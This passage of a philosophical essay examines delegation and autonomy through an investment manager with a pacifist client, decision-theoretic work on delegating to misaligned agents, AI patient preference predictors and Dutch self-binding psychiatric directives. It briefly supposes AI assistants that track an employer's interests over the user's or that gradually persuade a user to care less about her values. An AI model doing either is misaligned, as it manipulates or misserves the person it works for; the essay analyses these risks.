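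An exact copy does what Clara would do today, so she can follow its choices and notice when it makes a mistake. But it repeats her mistakes, such as selling in a crash, and may get stuck in poor routines. It may also miss changes in what she wants. If a neighbouring country is invaded and Clara comes to accept investing in some defensive weapons, a copy made when she opened the account will still refuse them.

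An idealised version may invest better, but Clara will find it harder to understand. Suppose it buys shares in a drone maker because it infers that she would approve if she knew the company's drones mostly deliver medicine. Clara sees the word "drones" and can't tell whether this is a clever inference or an error. Kuilman and colleagues worry that a user in this position may accept a bad result because she assumes the assistant knows better. Clara could ask it to explain every choice, but that would use much of the time she hoped to save.

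They doubt that there is an easy solution, because checking a preference is unlikely to be much quicker than working it out. For Clara it often is much quicker. Finding the best mix of funds might take an analyst weeks, but she can say in a second whether she is willing to own a missile maker. The agent can therefore idealise her choice of means and still take her word about weapons. She has no attachment to selling in a crash and would be glad if the agent stopped her.

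This solution works less well for a company that makes engines for both airliners and fighter jets. Clara may have no ready answer, and the agent should then ask her instead of guessing what a wiser Clara would say. It should also ask her again from time to time, in case her views have changed. (An agent could also achieve a perfect fit by gradually persuading her to care less about weapons, which is a different kind of danger.)

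### Responding to Clara's reasons

If a fund without arms makers has the best prospects this year and Martin buys it for that reason alone, Clara gets everything she wants. But if the arms fund does better next year, he will switch to it.

Kuilman and colleagues explain what is missing with a condition called tracking. It comes from the theory of meaningful human control, which began in the debate about autonomous weapons and which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed in 2018 from philosophical work on moral responsibility. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if their reasons were different. The theory also requires tracing, which means that what the system does can be traced to a person who understands it and can reasonably answer for it. That person need not be in control at the moment something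 goes wrong. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive.

We can test whether Martin tracks Clara's pacifism by imagining different facts. Would he have considered the arms fund if she were not a pacifist? If the fund he bought later takes a stake in a missile maker, will he sell the fund? A single purchase can fit Clara's values by luck, but she has put Martin in charge for years, and his control will stay in accord with her values only if he responds to them.

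A system can also track the wrong person's reasons. In an example from Kuilman and colleagues, an assistant leaves flights out of its user's travel options because other people's interests outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. She doesn't have meaningful control over that assistant, though someone else may. Similarly, if Martin's employer wants him to favour its own funds and he reliably does, he is tracking his employer's reason rather than Clara's.

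An honest manager may also be unable to track every client's reasons. If Martin runs one pooled fund for ten thousand people, he can't satisfy both Clara and a client who wants to support the defence industry. The best he can do is tell them what the fund holds so they can decide whether to invest.

### When a misaligned manager is worth hiring

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs. Few investors want to pay fees, but many hire an adviser because he knows more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this makes sense. It considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the principal, or delegator, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach). The principal may be uncertain about all of this. Both parties maximise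 expected utility, meaning they assign a number to each outcome, weight it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total.

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish universal delegation from context-specific delegation. In universal delegation, the principal is willing to let the agent make any decision. Context-specific delegation covers only certain kinds of decision, or only has to have good results on average.

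First suppose that Clara and Martin have the same values and differ only in their beliefs. According to a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021, universal delegation is then rational exactly when Clara "totally trusts" Martin. This means that whenever she learns that he expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she expects the same:

> E_C[X | E_M(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

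Here E_C is Clara's expectation and E_M is Martin's. Suppose one of two funds will do better, and Clara gives each a 50% chance of being that fund. She gains 1 if she chooses the better one and loses 1 if she chooses the worse one, so her expected gain is 0 if she decides alone. Martin gives the first fund an 80% chance when it is the better one, and the second a 90% chance when that one is better. He chooses correctly either way, so delegating is worth 1 to her, even though he is never certain.

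Once their values differ, universal delegation becomes much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove a second theorem, which assumes that Martin is certain of his own beliefs and values and that the range of possible options is rich enough. Imagine that Clara learns exactly what Martin believes and cares about, and takes this into account. Universal delegation is rational only if, whenever she would still prefer option *a* to option *b*, he prefers it too:

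> If E_C[u(a) | Martin's beliefs and values] > E_C[u(b) | Martin's beliefs and values], then E_M[v(a)] > E_M[v(b)]

Here *u* measures how good an outcome is for Clara, and *v* how good it is for Martin. The condition is also sufficient. A single disagreement over two options violates it, because "any decision at all" includes a choice between just those two. If Clara prefers a fund without arms makers that returns 6% to an arms fund that returns 7%, and Martin prefers the arms fund, she should not let him decide everything, however skilled he is.

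But Clara can leave out the decisions they disagree on. Once she excludes arms makers, Martin's indifference to weapons no longer affects his choices, and they both want the best return from the remaining investments.

They can even disagree about some of the remaining choices. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is far too cautious. He says there is a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain, and a 40% chance when it is certain to stay dry. The principal knows this but has no information of her own. If the only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, she never does worse by leaving it to him, whatever the ticket costs. If it costs 90 cents and he says 60%, she would want to buy it and he would refuse. But on her own she wouldn't have bought it either, so she loses nothing by delegating.

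A difference in attitudes to risk doesn't rule out delegation either. In another example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each with equal probability. Alice would leave it closed because the average is −$12.50. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but he is more cautious than Alice and values each gain or loss by the square root of its size. His decisions would earn her about $10 to $23 on average before his fee, depending on whether he opens the box when he is indifferent. She would therefore gain on average by hiring him for $5, but not for the $50 that Herrmann and colleagues conclude she should pay.

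Reach matters because a delegate may face different decisions than the delegator would. Suppose Alice can open three boxes, which earn her an average of about 0.67 each if she leaves the bad one closed. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two boxes that always pay, so his average is 1.9. Alice gains from delegating to him although he reasons no better than she does. Martin may likewise have access to funds that are closed to private investors. But somebody may also offer him a stake in a military start-up, an investment that would offend Clara's values and that she could never have made herself.

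Herrmann and colleagues account for reach by comparing how well the principal would do on the problems she would face with how well the agent would do on the problems it would face. Each one's score is the expected loss from wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so lower is better. The principal should delegate if the agent's score is no higher than hers.

They acknowledge that real people and AI systems rarely maximise expected utility as the model assumes, and they treat the model as a benchmark. They argue that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even between ideally rational parties, it will be harder still with AI systems whose aims nobody fully understands. That is a good reason to be wary of unlimited mandates, but for a limited mandate like Clara's, the answer depends on the numbers.

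### Working out Clara's choice

Suppose someone has to choose between two funds for Clara every few months. Picking the better one is worth 100 points to her, and the worse one 0. A pick that offends her pacifism is worth −50, however much it earns. Clara picks the better fund 60% of the time and never invests in arms makers, so her own picks are worth 60 points on average.

Martin picks the better fund 80% of the time, which would be worth 80 if he never offended her values. If a share *q* of his picks offends them, and he is right 80% of the time in the rest, delegating is worth

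> 80(1 − q) − 50q = 80 − 130q

If one pick in ten offends, this comes to 67, so Clara still does better by delegating. The two options are equally good when *q* is 20/130, or about 15%.

Clara may also care about making the choice herself. If that is worth 10 points to her, her own picks are worth 70 in total, and she should keep control at a rate of 10%. The break-even rate falls to about 8%.

| Share of Martin's picks that offend | Value of delegating | Best choice if deciding is worth nothing to Clara | Best choice if deciding is worth 10 |
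|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | Delegate | Delegate |
| 5% | 73.5 | Delegate | Delegate |
| 10% | 67 | Delegate | Keep control |
| 15% | 60.5 | Delegate, just | Keep control |
| 20% | 54 | Keep control | Keep control |

These figures assume that offending picks are no more likely than others to be profitable, but Martin is tempted by the arms fund because it does well. If every offending pick replaces one that would otherwise have been right, delegating is worth only 65 when 10% of his picks offend, and the break-even rate is about 13%. Clara might also overlook some arms makers herself. If 5% of her own picks offend, they are worth 54.5 on average, and she could tolerate a rate of almost 20% from Martin.

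An exclusion list is probably better than either option. Suppose the list rules out some good funds, so Martin finds the better fund only 75% of the time, but he never picks one that offends Clara. Delegating is then worth 75, which is more than both 67 and 70. Clara also keeps the decision that matters most to her, so she may lose less than 10 points by letting him make the others.

### What deciding for oneself is worth

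The 10 points are made up, but economists have tried to measure what people will pay to stay in control. This is hard because someone who refuses to delegate may simply expect to do better herself.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to separate valuing control for itself from valuing what it brings. Participants could keep a decision or delegate it to a partner, and they stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make for them to prefer delegating. At that minimum, the two options should be equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble, and participants then put a price on both gambles with no decision right attached. If a participant valued the gamble from delegating more highly, the difference showed how much she had been willing to give up for control. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond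 what they stood to gain from them.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants briefly saw quiz questions that they or a partner would later answer, and estimated their own and their partner's chances of getting them right. They then made a series of choices between two bets, which paid $20 if either the participant answered one question correctly or the partner answered a different one correctly. The estimates let the researchers distinguish overconfidence from a wish for control. Based on those estimates, people who only wanted the most money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but the participants did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

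If Clara is like the average participant, control is worth about 5 to 9 points to her, or 8% to 15% of the 60 she can expect from her own picks. At an offence rate of 10%, delegating gains her 7 points, which is within that range. So even if the experiment measures how much Clara cares about control, we can't tell from it whether she should hire Martin.

People also varied widely around the average. In a 2012 working paper on the experiment, Owens and colleagues reported that, of the 69 participants who made consistent trade-offs between money and control, 45 showed no premium by the stricter measure, 18 paid to keep control and 6 paid to avoid it. That last group is small, but Steffel and Williams also found that people sometimes delegate to escape responsibility.

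To test whether participants avoided betting on their partners because they knew little about them, the researchers gave some participants more information, such as the partner's score on an earlier quiz. They found little evidence that this reduced the premium. But betting on one's own answer is different from choosing one's own investments. Participants may have enjoyed relying on their own skill, whereas Clara may want a say over what she owns even if she finds choosing funds tedious.

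The working paper also points out that losing money through overconfidence is plainly a mistake, but giving up money to keep control may not be. If Clara knows that Martin is better at picking funds and still prefers to do it herself, she isn't necessarily being irrational.

### Profit without respect

If Martin took over Clara's account without asking, and one in ten of his picks offended her values, his control would still be worth 67 to her. The calculation gives the same result whether she hired him or he got hold of her password. Clara can use expected value to work out whether she would gain from hiring Martin, but not whether he has any right to act for her.

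A person can also benefit from delegating to an agent that doesn't share her goals or values. Herrmann and colleagues note that this is possible even if the agent is trying to do as badly as possible for her, provided that its worst option is better than her best. Suppose Martin dislikes Clara and always picks the least profitable fund available to him, but even that fund earns her more than she could earn alone. Hiring him may be sensible, but he isn't guided by her goals or values at all, and she gains only because he has no worse fund to pick.

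Two managers can also invest Clara's money in arms makers equally often and still treat her very differently. One tries to avoid arms makers but sometimes misses one, for example because a fund owns it through a subsidiary, and he sells the fund as soon as he finds out. The other knowingly buys arms makers whenever the extra return seems large enough to him. If 10% of each manager's picks include arms makers and the two are otherwise equally good, they have the same expected value. But the first manager is guided by Clara's pacifism and makes mistakes, while the second decides for her when extra return outweighs it.

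With the numbers above, five or six of Martin's inoffensive picks make up for one that offends. An offending pick leaves Clara 110 points worse off than one of her own, and his other picks leave her 20 points better off on average. But this result depends on scoring an offence at −50. If 10% of Martin's picks offend, Clara should keep control when an offence is worse than −120, even if she places no value on deciding for herself. If only 1% offend, delegating is better for her unless an offence is worse than −1,920.

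It isn't clear that any number is right. Suppose Clara learns after ten good years that some of her money came from cluster bombs, and Martin points to her total returns. She might find this beside the point, or even insulting, because more money doesn't answer a complaint about where the money came from. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that researchers should stop taking expected utility theory for granted and study how people actually compare and act on their values.

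One alternative is to give pacifism absolute priority, so that no amount of money can outweigh an offence. Clara could then not accept even a one-in-a-million risk of owning an arms maker for a better return. She would probably have to keep her savings in cash, and she might still worry about what the bank did with it. Few pacifists live like this, and it would be odd to say that the others are not really committed.

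A core value is something a person would not give up lightly, but might give up when enough is at stake. Clara should decide how much is enough. She might tell Martin to avoid arms makers unless doing so would cost her more than three percentage points of return a year, or allow him to buy companies that earn less than 1% of their revenue from weapons. If he buys a fund under one of these rules, his choice accords with her values because she decided how much they should count. If he decides that himself and buys the same fund, his choice does not accord with her values, even if he earns good returns elsewhere. Those returns may still give her a reason to keep him as her manager, once she has told him what he may not buy.

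## Deciding by the values of a patient who cannot decide

Martin had Clara's permission to invest her savings but ignored her values. Someone can also do the reverse, deciding strictly by a person's values without her permission. Helen, a retired surveyor of sixty-eight, is unconscious after a severe stroke. An operation to relieve the pressure on her brain would probably save her life, but she would probably never speak or understand speech again. Without it she will almost certainly die within days. She has left no instructions and named nobody to decide for her, so by law the decision falls to her brother Paul, whom she sees at Christmas. Her friend Anita, who has had lunch with her every week for thirty years, remembers her saying that a life without conversation would be no life at all.

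This is one of the most sensitive objects of control, and Helen hasn't delegated it. If Paul decides as her values require, does he respect her autonomy?

### Three ways to decide for someone else

Doctors first look for the patient's own instructions. If there are none, as the Technical University of Munich explains in *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, relatives or legal representatives must work out what she would presumably want. If an emergency leaves no time for that, the doctors act in her best interests.

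A person who writes an advance directive states, while competent, which treatments she would accept or refuse. Doctors who follow it serve both of Enoch's senses of autonomy. They carry out a decision that she made herself, which respects her sovereignty, and she presumably made it in line with her deep commitments, which protects her from alienation. The more a directive leaves to interpretation, the less it serves sovereignty. "No heroic measures" would not tell Paul whether this operation counts as heroic. (Directives that aim to override what a patient says later raise a further problem, but Helen is saying nothing.)

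The second standard, substituted judgement, is to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides it into the counterfactual question of what she would have decided in her present circumstances if she had been able to, and the normative claim that others ought to act on that decision. Paul could be sure that Helen would refuse the operation and still reject the normative claim because he thinks a life should be saved whenever possible. Substituted judgement serves non-alienation, since it aims to make what happens to Helen fit what she cares about, but it doesn't serve sovereignty, because Helen doesn't make the decision herself.

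Under the third standard, best interests, others choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), a review of the arguments, the patient's preferences are central to this standard too. A life Helen would hate is hardly good for her. But whoever applies the standard weighs her preferences against other things, such as survival and comfort, so the standard only partly protects her from alienation and doesn't give her the final say.

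Substituted judgement relies on consent that nobody gave. Enoch examines two objections to this in the case of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has an effect only if someone uses it. Similarly, a runner doesn't get a medal merely because she would have won under other conditions. The second is that the patient would have agreed for reasons, such as wanting to go on living, and those reasons already seem to justify the transfusion without imagined consent.

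The second objection is less damaging to Helen's case. If Paul refuses the operation because conversation matters so much to her, he is guided by her values, whether or not we call this hypothetical consent. His reason is specific to her, since another patient with the same stroke might have wanted to live on without conversation. The first objection is harder to answer, and better information about Helen's wishes would not weaken it.

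### The proxy she might have appointed

Suppose Helen had signed a form that made Anita her proxy, the person who decides for her if she can't. That would have been a delegation, and probably a valid one, because Helen was competent, nobody pressed her, and it covered only medical treatment while she was incapacitated. She could have revoked it any day before the stroke. She can't revoke it now, but an arrangement for when she can't decide could hardly work otherwise.

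Paul's authority comes from a statute instead. Most US states have a standard ranking of relatives who may decide for a patient who chose nobody, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* They call anyone who decides for a patient a surrogate, whether the patient or the law chose that person.

In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' wishes no more accurately than surrogates assigned by law. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. So the general case for appointing a proxy can't rest on accuracy. Anita would have had Helen's authorisation and Paul doesn't, which matters to sovereignty even if both would refuse the operation. If Anita had misjudged what Helen wanted, her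 decision would have lacked accord, but Helen would still have chosen who made it.

If Helen knew that the law would let her brother Paul decide for her and was content with that, leaving the form blank came close to choosing him. But people also leave such forms blank because they don't know the rule or don't like to think about dying, so a blank form alone isn't a delegation.

### How well relatives know

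Nobody can check a surrogate's answer against what an unconscious patient wants, so researchers ask competent people what they would want in imaginary situations and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

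In a 2006 review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment necessary to save or sustain life. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Physicians did worse than surrogates in several of the studies.

Later figures are similar. The 2024 review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that agreement ranged from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. The findings are more mixed on whether talking helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no more accurate after explicitly discussing the patient's preferences. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study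 of 60 pairs in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values. These studies are too small to overturn the general finding, but they make it too early to tell families that such conversations are useless.

Raw percentages can also make relatives seem better at predicting a patient's wishes than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for an imaginary stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who answered "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

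The researchers corrected for this with kappa, a statistic that compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side says yes:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement in about 95.1% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In another of the four scenarios, kappa was slightly below zero. The surrogates knew what most people want but little about how their own relative differed from most people, which is what matters for a patient with unusual values.

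Some of these mistakes may come from surrogates' own attitudes. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), people believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own, and differences in how they felt about risk may explain some of their errors. Other surrogates focus more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences, as 78% did in a study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* (2019). If Paul approves the operation because he thinks Helen ought to live, better information about her wishes may not change his mind.

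### Predicting the patient's choice

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a computer might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple rule, which they based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she would refuse. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68% probably because the researchers could use only scenarios that were relatively easy, many of them about comas and resuscitation.)

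In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. A large survey would record people's treatment preferences along with their age, gender and other characteristics, and an algorithm would use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that the estimate might be accurate yet unrelated to the patient's own reasons. It would then fail the tracking condition from the theory of meaningful human control, because the estimate would change if Helen were younger or a man, but not if she cared less about conversation.

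*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalised version to meet this objection. Developers would fine-tune an existing large language model, or train it further, on the patient's own material, which could include her emails and blog posts, medical records, recorded conversations with her doctor, and answers to questionnaires. They could give the medical material more weight by showing it to the model more often. The model would then estimate which treatment she would prefer, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strong and certain both preferences are.

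In one example, a 26-year-old woman has been in a vegetative state for six months, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor that uses population data might find that most young women like her would not want tube feeding to continue, while a personalised one might infer from her writing that she would want it to.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design. Most of the evidence comes from systems that work differently.

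Georg Starke and colleagues built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, according to TUM's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. One model used demographic data, a second used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate. That is a modest improvement on the usual 68% for surrogates, but the comparison with partners is more informative because they were part of the same study.

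Language models have predicted about as well when given a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five of a patient's answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same project, reports that the data came from 50 synthetic patients modelled on real people's choices about cancer care. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions comparing two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost.

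Two smaller projects report higher figures. Sim and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI proxy for decisions about resuscitation, and its choices matched theirs more than 80% of the time, though they disagreed about what role it should play. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, where Earp works, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype also shows users which values lie behind each suggestion, and a good explanation may persuade them to accept it. An unconscious patient can't be persuaded in this way, so agreement with competent users could overstate how well such a system would predict her preferences.

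Earp and colleagues also cite work at Stanford and Google DeepMind in which language models simulated 1,052 people based on long interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched only 68%.

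Average accuracy also matters less for Helen than accuracy when she differs from other people. Starke and Ralf Jox, another of the predictor's developers, worry that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and that only tests can settle it. A useful test would measure how often the model is right about people who disagree with the majority, since relatives did so badly with them in the stroke study.

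Marchegiani (2026) thinks that personalised predictors are unnecessary or unhelpful, and that AI should instead retrieve what the patient herself said. If a program finds an email in which Helen wrote, after visiting a friend in a nursing home, that she would rather die than lose her speech, Paul can read it, ask Anita about it and judge whether Helen meant it. He can't do much with only a 74% probability that she would refuse. But Earp and colleagues also imagine a predictor that cites such an email as the reason for its prediction, and if Helen never wrote about the subject, there may be nothing to retrieve.

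### Why a correct prediction is not a choice

Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that using a predictor would not respect a patient's autonomy even if the predictor were never wrong, because respecting autonomy requires more than delivering the right treatment. He would justify predictors on other grounds, such as honouring the patient's unique identity or easing the burden on her relatives.

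He argues in part that the opposite view has an unacceptable implication. If doctors can respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by acting on her presumed values, they should be able to respect a competent patient's autonomy in the same way. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer this, and claim to have respected her autonomy.

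Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that this doesn't follow. When a patient can choose, her current choice has priority, and deceiving her undermines it. When she can't, others should look for her advance directive first and then for her general values. They add that this respect is for the autonomy she used to have, and that it comes in degrees. If respect always required explicit consent to the specific treatment, following an advance directive could violate a patient's autonomy whenever the directive didn't foresee the exact situation.

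This answers the argument about placebos. Their other examples of accepted practice are less helpful. A person who gives broad consent to the storage of her tissue for research has at least consented to something, as has a patient who renews a prescription, but Helen has not. Emergency treatment of unconscious patients is closer to her case, but doctors can justify it by the patient's welfare without appealing to autonomy.

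Suppose that two years ago, while Helen was under anaesthetic for a hernia operation, her surgeon noticed a harmless cyst. He knew from a perfect predictor that she would want it out, so he removed it, although he could have waited until the afternoon and asked her. Like the woman whose friend ordered the right dish without asking, Helen could still complain that the decision was hers, and she could have made it within hours. Better technology can't remove this complaint, because the prediction was already perfect.

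After the stroke, nobody can wait until the afternoon. Paul doesn't take the decision from Helen, because the stroke has already left her unable to make it, and she has no complaint against him like the one against the surgeon. But that doesn't mean she has decided. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians by Benzinger and colleagues, makes a similar point. Prediction and decision-making by relatives both seem futile if autonomy is understood as sovereignty, but both can be valuable if it is understood as authenticity, in the sense that treatment fits the patient's preferences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) likewise holds that predictions reconstruct a patient's likely preferences but don't express her will.

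Schwan asked whether a personalised predictor should estimate the choice the patient would make or the choice that best fits her values, a question that separates the two senses even more sharply. Earp and colleagues favour her values. Their example is a patient who, while competent, refused injected drugs because she was terrified of needles. Her doctors had to accept the refusal. Earp and colleagues think that once she is unconscious, the fear is no reason to withhold the drugs if she otherwise wants to live. That seems right, but it means that the best substituted judgement can go against the decision she would have made. It then serves non-alienation but overrides a choice that sovereignty would have required her doctors to respect if she had been awake.

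### Who patients want to decide

Patients may also care about how others decide for them. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz bases an objection to predictors on this. Helen might have wanted Anita to decide even if a machine would be more accurate, or she might have been appalled at the thought of software reading her letters. If so, a predictor could find the right treatment in a way that conflicts with her values.

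Earp and colleagues would use the personalised predictor to estimate these preferences too. That helps if Helen cared mainly about who decides. It is awkward if she objected to software reading her letters, because the predictor could detect that objection only by reading them.

The evidence on what patients want is incomplete. Shalowitz and colleagues thought that relying on families seemed consistent with patients' preferences, but they left open whether patients care more about who decides or about what gets decided. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that patients in earlier research strongly supported using predictors of their preferences. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for the paper, 21 supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many surrogates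 thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

A patient can support a predictor because she hopes it will help her family, without wanting it to overrule them. These findings therefore don't show whether patients would put their earlier wishes or their relatives' judgement first when the two conflict. Patients probably differ on this. If Helen would rather leave a hard choice to her brother Paul than hold him to something she once said over lunch, then deciding by her values means letting him decide, even if he chooses the wrong treatment.

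The surest way to find out is to ask people while they can answer. Several commentators have suggested that a predictor could draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve. Helen could also have authorised the predictor, or Anita with its help, to deal with situations the directive didn't cover. The prediction would then have been part of her own decision, and those who relied on it would be acting on her authority. None of this helps people who never get round to it, and decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success.

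### What accord can do without delegation

Nobody can meet the stronger version of the working test in Helen's case, since it requires both a valid delegation and accord for any sensitive object. If Paul approves the operation, he decides without her authority, and if he refuses it or does nothing, he still determines whether she lives. The stronger version would therefore rule out every option he has, including the one she would have wanted. It needs an exception for cases in which someone must decide and the person can't.

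In such cases, accord is the most that anyone can do for Helen's autonomy, and it matters a good deal. If Paul refuses the operation because of what conversation meant to her, her life ends in keeping with her commitments, whereas if he approves it because he can't bear to lose her, he may leave her in the life she dreaded. If only non-alienation matters, Paul's refusal fully respects her autonomy. If sovereignty matters too, part of her autonomy is still missing, though Paul isn't to blame. So accord limits the damage when delegation is impossible, but it can't replace a delegation that someone could have asked for. If a hospital had three weeks' warning of Helen's incapacity and never asked whom she trusted, predicting her wishes correctly would not excuse that failure.

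It may also matter whether Helen could decide for herself later. If she had a fair chance of recovering enough to understand a question and squeeze a hand, Paul would have a reason to approve the operation, because she could regain the final say only if she lived. That reason is strong when nobody knows much about her values, but weaker when Anita remembers them clearly, because keeping the decision open for Helen might mean months of the silence she wanted to avoid.

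## Binding one's later self in psychiatry and brain stimulation

Helen's brother had to work out what she would have wanted because she couldn't tell him. Eva, a translator in Utrecht with bipolar disorder, has given her doctors two conflicting instructions. She is healthy for long periods but has occasional episodes of depression or of mania, a state of extreme energy and confidence. In her last manic episode she stopped sleeping, borrowed €30,000 to open a hotel and threw away her medicine because she felt wonderful. Last summer, when she was well, she told her doctors in writing to admit her to hospital and treat her if another manic episode began, even if she refused. It is now March, and she hasn't slept for four nights, is bidding for another hotel and is refusing both admission and treatment.

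If the doctors take her to hospital, they disobey her. If they leave her alone, they disobey what she wrote last summer.

### How a self-binding directive works

Eva's document is a self-binding directive, also known as a Ulysses contract, after the Latin name for Odysseus. Most people use advance directives to refuse treatment, but Eva uses hers to request it and to tell her doctors to ignore her if she later says no. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) write in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that people have promoted such directives since the 1970s as a way to limit the damage from severe episodes.

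According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a Dutch interview study, the Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law provides for such directives. The first rules, published in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2006), allowed psychiatric hospitals to admit and treat unwilling patients who had agreed to this earlier, while competent. The rules have applied since 2008 and are now part of a newer act on compulsory mental healthcare.

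Under that act, Eva must be at least sixteen and able to assess her own interests reasonably. She draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. They describe the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, the kinds of care she allows, and the longest time it may last. They also state when the care should end, when the directive expires, and which relatives or friends to contact. An independent doctor or other designated expert certifies that she is competent to make this decision. Eva, the clinician and the care provider's medical director then sign the directive.

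A person writing a directive for her own future manic episodes would do well to choose a trigger that other people can observe. "Three nights without sleep and a plan to buy property" is harder to dispute than "when I am manic".

When the clinician thinks the trigger has occurred, he can admit Eva only after a second, independent psychiatrist has reviewed the case and a judge has authorised the treatment (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*). Her situation must also meet the general criteria for compulsory care. Her disorder must be causing serious harm or a considerable risk of it, and voluntary or less burdensome care must be insufficient. Serious harm can include financial harm.

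The government has drafted a bill to make this procedure clearer and faster. Its explanatory memorandum, *Memorie van toelichting*, says that if Eva resists and can't reasonably assess her interests at that moment, her doctors should in principle still apply the directive. The psychiatrist would have to confirm that the circumstances she described have arisen, and the judge would rule within three working days. *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, the text of the act with the proposed changes, would also let the clinician start temporary compulsory care once the prosecutor has applied to the judge.

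The directive limits the doctors as well as Eva. According to the memorandum, neither the medical director nor the prosecutor may depart from the directive. If she allowed medication but not seclusion, they couldn't use the directive to seclude her.

The care should end when the conditions she set for ending it are met, and at the latest when her maximum period runs out. She can change or withdraw the directive at any time, but only by repeating the same steps, including the assessment of her competence, so in practice she cannot revoke it in the middle of a manic episode.

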